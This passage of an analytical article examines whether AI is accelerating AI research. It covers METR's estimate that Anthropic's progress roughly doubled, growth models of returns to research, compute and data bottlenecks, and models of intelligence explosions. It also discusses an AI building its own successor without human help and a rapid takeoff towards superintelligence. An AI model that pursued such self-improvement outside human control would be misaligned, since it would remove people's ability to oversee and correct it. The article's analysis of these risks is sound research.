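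The confidence interval reflects only the statistical uncertainty in the trend, and METR's overall judgement was more cautious. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and not all the METR staff who worked on the project agreed with it.

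The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, and its report on Claude Haiku 5.5 a few weeks later estimated 1.7. METR's figure was higher still, which METR attributes to including three newer, unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The three estimates therefore don't show that progress sped up further in the autumn.

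### How METR inferred the cause

METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company without AI, so it had to rule out other explanations. It started from the view that a large acceleration would be surprising in itself, because ideas get harder to find and AI progress depends on increasing amounts of compute. To speed up that much, a laboratory would probably need to increase some other input dramatically.

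METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative to AI as an explanation, hadn't caused the acceleration. Compute has been growing rapidly, but steady growth in compute brings only steady gains on a capabilities index, so it could explain a faster rise only if its growth had sped up.

Anthropic's use of AI increased dramatically. METR found that surveys and interviews were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, though they were hard to interpret. Employees said AI contributed more by helping people do research than by working fully autonomously, but there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

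METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae reports METR's best estimate as about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. In the index example, nine of the 19 points are additional progress, so AI would account for about seven of them. Without the increase in AI's help since October 2025, the index would be rising by about 12 points a year.

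This is a reasonable inference, but it depends on whether METR considered all the important alternative explanations. A larger staff, more experiment compute, better training data or one unusually good idea could each speed up progress. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It could investigate some of these using data on staff numbers and on which people had contributed most. But the 80 per cent figure is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, not an experimental result.

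The calculation also measures only the change since 2025. If AI had already made research somewhat faster by then, the 10 points a year in the example includes that help, and the total benefit compared with a laboratory that used no AI would be larger.

### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details about possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than they should on such an important question.

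Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

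McCandlish's agreement adds some support, since he has seen the evidence. But it isn't independent, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial reason to welcome a report of rapid progress. METR is more independent because it relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies do give it free use of their models. Outsiders can therefore have some confidence that METR reported what it believed, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence justifies that belief.

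### Could the acceleration be an illusion?

Anthropic's public releases seem to show less of a speedup. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in 2026, and that its rate didn't otherwise change.

Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, replies that the acceleration becomes visible only with the unreleased models. These models do make the single-jump explanation harder to believe, but they also complicate measurement, because a model may finish training months before the public can use it. A reliable comparison has to use the same kind of date for every model. Dating older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training would make progress appear to speed up even if its pace had not changed.

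In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests that publicly released models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. This doesn't settle whether progress has sped up, because abilities can improve rapidly at a steady rate.

Another possible explanation is a temporary boost from the reinforcement-learning stage of training. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reported that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on compute. A laboratory that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning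 can increase that share tenfold without buying any chips, but only twice before it reaches 100 per cent.

Such a shift could speed up progress even if total training compute grew no faster. METR was able to check for one because Anthropic provided separate training compute figures for each area. Readers can't repeat the check. METR thinks other causes were also important in late 2025, and reinforcement learning may be one of them.

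The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which METR lists among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025, but a company in its position would normally have managed 13. A rise of 19 points a year would then be only about 1.5 times the normal rate, and some of the apparent acceleration would be recovery from a slow period.

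The index's focus on tasks that are easy to check could also exaggerate the acceleration. But METR points out that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, which would make 1.9 too low.

None of these objections is a strong reason to think that Anthropic's progress hasn't sped up at all. Even METR's low figure of 1.3 would be a substantial change for a laboratory. The objections apply more strongly to the claim that AI alone has doubled the pace. Kwa's calculation from code uses completely different data and gives a speed-up of about 1.8. But it relies on a guess about coding time and a rough formula for the effect of compute, so its agreement with METR's result is encouraging but not very strong confirmation.

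The difference between a real acceleration and a doubling due to AI also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Yet if AI caused only 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the increase in its help since 2025 would have multiplied the pace by about 1.6, less than the "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" that Anthropic wrote about in April.

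## Would the speed-up feed on itself?

The speed-up would feed on itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than it slows it down by making the next improvement harder to find. Otherwise, a laboratory that has doubled its pace over a year may stay at that pace. Most attempts to calculate the balance between these two effects adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

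### The growth model

Let S be software efficiency, or how much a laboratory can do with a fixed set of chips, and let R be the research input. The model says that

growth rate of S = c × Rᵃ × S⁻ᵇ,

where c is a constant. The exponent a shows how much additional research speeds up progress. If a were 1, twice the research would bring twice the progress, but researchers duplicate one another's work, so a is usually lower. The exponent b shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same research input produces half the growth once software has become four times as efficient.

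The returns to research effort, r, equal a/b. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is 1.2. Doubling the research input makes progress faster until efficiency has doubled 1.2 times. By then, ideas have become so much harder to find that growth is back to its old rate.

While people do the research, R rises only when the laboratory hires. Under full automation, the researchers are AI systems running on the laboratory's chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so R rises in proportion to S and

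growth rate of S = constant × Sᵃ⁻ᵇ.

If r is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves, and if r is below 1, growth continues but slows down. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2⁰·¹, so the next doubling takes only 0.93 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months and the eleventh takes three. If a is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. If the first again takes six months, the second takes 6.4 months and the eleventh takes a year.

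The times in the accelerating case add up to

6 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 90 months,

so the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 7.5 years. Something has to stop this earlier. After 33 doublings, a little under seven years from the start, software would be almost nine billion times as efficient, and the next doubling would take 18 days. But a calculation can't be simplified forever, and chips need time to carry out each experiment.

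### When experiments limit progress

The model so far treats research as labour alone, although it also requires experiment compute. A simple way to include both is

R = L⁰·⁵ × E⁰·⁵,

where L is labour and E is experiment compute. If the laboratory gets no more chips, E stays fixed while L rises with S, so R rises only with the square root of S. This cuts r from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling then takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so automation gives progress a boost that gradually fades. In this example, growth would speed up only if labour's weight were above 0.83.

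However, better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a useful trial takes half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many, and r stays at 1.2. This works if researchers can learn what they need from trials of a fixed difficulty, but not if they have to test ideas at, say, a tenth of the scale of the largest model they can train. In that case, a more efficient laboratory uses its chips to train a better model, and a trial at a tenth of that scale still takes a tenth of the chips.

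Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) interpret the study's limited data as suggesting that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about much larger models, but researchers already make some useful predictions from very small experiments and might learn to make better predictions.

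### Can more labour make up for too few chips?

The answer depends on the number σ from Kwa's calculation, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights, the general formula is

R = (0.5Lᵖ + 0.5Eᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes the simpler formula above. The table shows how much faster research gets when labour increases and experiment compute stays the same.

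| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, research can never get more than twice as fast without more chips, whereas if σ is 2, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips. But the three cases look nearly the same when labour only doubles, so a laboratory's past experience with modest changes in staff is a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers would achieve.

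Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in relative prices. If compute gets cheaper compared with researchers' pay and a company moves much of its spending to compute, then compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

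Some work may also be impossible to speed up, however many researchers or chips a laboratory has. If this is a fifth of the work, research can never become five times as fast, for the same reason that a faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training. Making the rest ten times as fast would make research as a whole 3.6 times as fast, and making it a hundred times as fast would make the whole only 4.8 times as fast. Near this limit, further improvements in AI add almost nothing to the research effort, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

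The cap rises if AI learns to do more of the remaining work. Speeding up half of that last fifth would raise it from fivefold to tenfold. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could lead to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

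Training data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In biology, improvement may depend more on slow laboratory work.

### How large is r?

Past data suggest software ideas get harder to find, so software progress doesn't accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson as part of this evidence. Whether AI labour could reverse the slowdown depends on r.

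For Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Whitfill estimated r in three areas of AI research by comparing software progress with the number of people publishing papers in each area. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration under full automation. But the 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three areas.

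Chan and colleagues average the three areas, which gives an a of 1.40 and a b of 1.01. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. They assume full automation and ignore shortages of compute and data. By the same arithmetic, infinitely many doublings would take 19 months, so the model breaks down completely shortly after the tenfold speed-up.

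An a of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. A likely reason is that laboratories were rapidly adding chips at the same time, so some of the gain attributed to researchers came from compute. If a and b were both half as large, r would be the same, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17 because the difference between a and b would be smaller. Knowing r exactly would therefore tell us whether progress accelerates under full automation, but not how quickly.

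Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with compute, which probably makes the estimates of r too high. If half of the apparent return to labour came from experiment compute, even the highest central estimate would fall from 1.9 to 0.95. Other omissions probably make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in later stages of training and in scaffolds, and they don't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones can't.

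Counting authors can bias the result in either direction. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. The available data also measure how efficiently laboratories train models, but the number of AI researchers they can run depends on how efficiently the trained models run. The value of r may differ between the two.

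### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

METR's assessment of Anthropic can also be used to look for feedback. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the company's pace, it must have increased its researchers' work by much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If an index had been rising by 10 points a year, with five from each, and compute still adds five, methods would have to improve three times as fast, adding 15 points, for the total to reach 20. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI.

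Better methods in turn require both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute grows at its usual rate, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times because the faster pace would have used up the easier ideas. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would get in one another's way.

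The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If training compute and methods contribute equally, an overall speed-up of 1.3, METR's low figure, requires an uplift of 2.6, while a speed-up of 3, its high figure, requires an uplift of 25. If AI was responsible for 80 per cent of a doubling, it added eight of the ten extra points in the example. Methods then have to improve 2.6 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 6.8. None of these figures includes the allowance for harder ideas.

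The result also depends on how easily labour can substitute for experiment compute. If σ is 2 rather than 1, doubling the pace at which methods improve takes only 3.3 times the labour, and tripling it takes 6.1 times. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour could double the pace without more experiment compute. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, labour and compute are probably better substitutes at Anthropic than a σ of 0.5 implies. Alternatively, the company may have greatly expanded its experiments, which would reduce the uplift needed. METR had relevant data, but outsiders cannot check because parts of its report are redacted.

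Cotra's allowance for harder ideas looks modest. If methods used to improve threefold a year, and the faster pace has already put them six months ahead of where they would have been, software is now about 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been. With an a of 1 and an r of 1.2, keeping up the pace then takes about 2.5 times as much labour, which would turn 4 to 9 into 10 to 22. A lower b would make this adjustment smaller.

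Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees report a similar gain, about 12-fold, in the company's informal polls, though these are weak evidence. Her argument makes a large uplift plausible if METR's estimate is right, but it doesn't establish the size of the uplift to within a factor of two.

It also doesn't show that the speed-up will compound. Ideas become harder to find over time, so progress would slow again unless better models kept increasing the uplift. Cotra says that if the speed-up does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

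### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and multiply three numbers to test for it:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from more efficient software.

For the speed-up to feed on itself, the product of the three numbers has to be greater than 1. The first is taken to be 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to increase research effort by at least about 15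 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI's help was worth nothing then and later made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point was

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent.

This is well below 15 per cent, and the true gain was probably even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Research effort also includes experiment compute, and if labour has half the weight, the gain falls to about 4 per cent a point.

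But the threshold is no more certain than the gain. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed for all stages of training, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, so each point has to add only about 7 per cent to research effort. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. Between the spring and October of 2026, the uplift that Anthropic's employees reported rose from 4 to 12. With half the weight on labour, that would add about 73 per cent to research effort. If the models they were using on those two occasions were less than about four index points apart, the recent gain per point would be above 15 per cent. The polls are too unreliable to establish this, but they are a good reason to keep repeating the calculation.

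Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun but could begin soon.

They also expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of training than others, which could cause "growth spurts". A spurt would end once the parts that AI can't improve used nearly all the compute. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

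Better methods may also need more training compute before they help, as the transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which better methods stop raising capability once they need more compute than a laboratory has, so it needs more chips to benefit further. But they also note that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected to have more chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers might look for different methods.

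Even if AI research did accelerate, the effects elsewhere might be uneven. AI could improve very quickly at optimising code and proving theorems, where it can check its results, but slowly at work for which there is little data. Useful AI systems also earn money that pays for more chips, which adds another feedback loop. This loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, which can face local opposition. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

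### How short can each round be?

AI systems improve in steps, although the growth model treats improvement as continuous. In each step, someone has to find a better method, train or modify a model with it, and put the new model to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps.

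Ord proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a month, only 12 can happen in a year, and each adds a finite amount. But progress could still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4 and the third by 16. Capability would be 128 times as high after nine months, and it would stay finite however long the pattern continued.

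Ord thinks it more likely that each round will eventually bring a roughly constant percentage gain. In the example where r is 1.2, suppose each round doubles efficiency and can't take less than a month. Over a little more than six years, doublings would speed up from one every six months to one a month. Growth would then be exponential, at six times its original rate, until software approached some upper limit.

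The minimum time needed to produce each generation of AI becomes a constraint well before progress would become infinitely fast. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. A laboratory could get around this by repeatedly improving one model with additional training or better scaffolds, or by making training faster. Ord expects improvements to scaffolds alone to run out quickly, as they seem to have done in the Darwin Gödel Machine. He also warns that progress ten times as fast as today's would be dangerous even if it never accelerated further, because a decade of advances would arrive every year.

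Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the problem more like Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor. He defines a reproduction number that compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder it makes that research. Small gains grow from one round to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the growth model above, the number is r multiplied by the share of potential gains that survives testing and makes it into the next AI model. If half are lost, an r of 1.2 gives a reproduction number of 0.6.

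More chips or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress is weak evidence of compounding. Slow progress is also weak evidence against it, because compounding can be slow. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and each round takes six months, the effect of a small improvement would, even at best, grow by 20 per cent a round and take almost two years to double. METR's doubled pace at Anthropic is compatible with a reproduction number above or below 1. To find the number, researchers would have to measure how much each new generation of models adds to research and how much harder further progress has become.

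A laboratory also gains from its rivals' work. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they could, because their combined number is 1.1. This could matter in AI because companies copy published methods, use one another's tools and hire one another's staff. Burtsev's simulations use illustrative values, so his model shows what to measure but not whether the industry is above the threshold.

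### What do researchers expect?

Chan and Winter's colleagues include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They consider an explosion driven by software alone possible and urge governments to prepare for one. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they think AI's help with research hasn't reached the necessary threshold but is likely approaching it. Some of them have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, though Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

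Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, or somewhere between 2 million and 200 million once they allow for uncertainty. They estimate that the chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that agents used in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, METR's set of engineering problems. The result assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use none of these chips to serve customers.

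No laboratory has ever had a workforce close to that large. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested growth models like this one only where growth was a few per cent a year. Millions of researchers might spend much of their time duplicating each other's ideas or waiting for each other's results. The forum post *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers several of the obstacles, including diminishing returns, costly experiments and the need to train new models from scratch. It concludes that none is decisive and that a period of dramatically faster progress is a real possibility.

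Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before the agents of 2026 existed. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it would naturally follow from automation, but they disagreed widely about when it might happen and how fast it would be. The interviewers had defined the term as exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, a weaker condition than a growth rate that keeps rising.

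The interviews are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who found the subject important were probably more likely to accept. The team found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. The academics were more sceptical, perhaps because they knew less about the laboratories' latest systems or because people who expect an explosion are more likely to join a laboratory.

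In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. About a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. That makes the forecasts look too low, at least for one company.

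In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In the growth model, such full automation leads to a lasting acceleration only if r is above 1.
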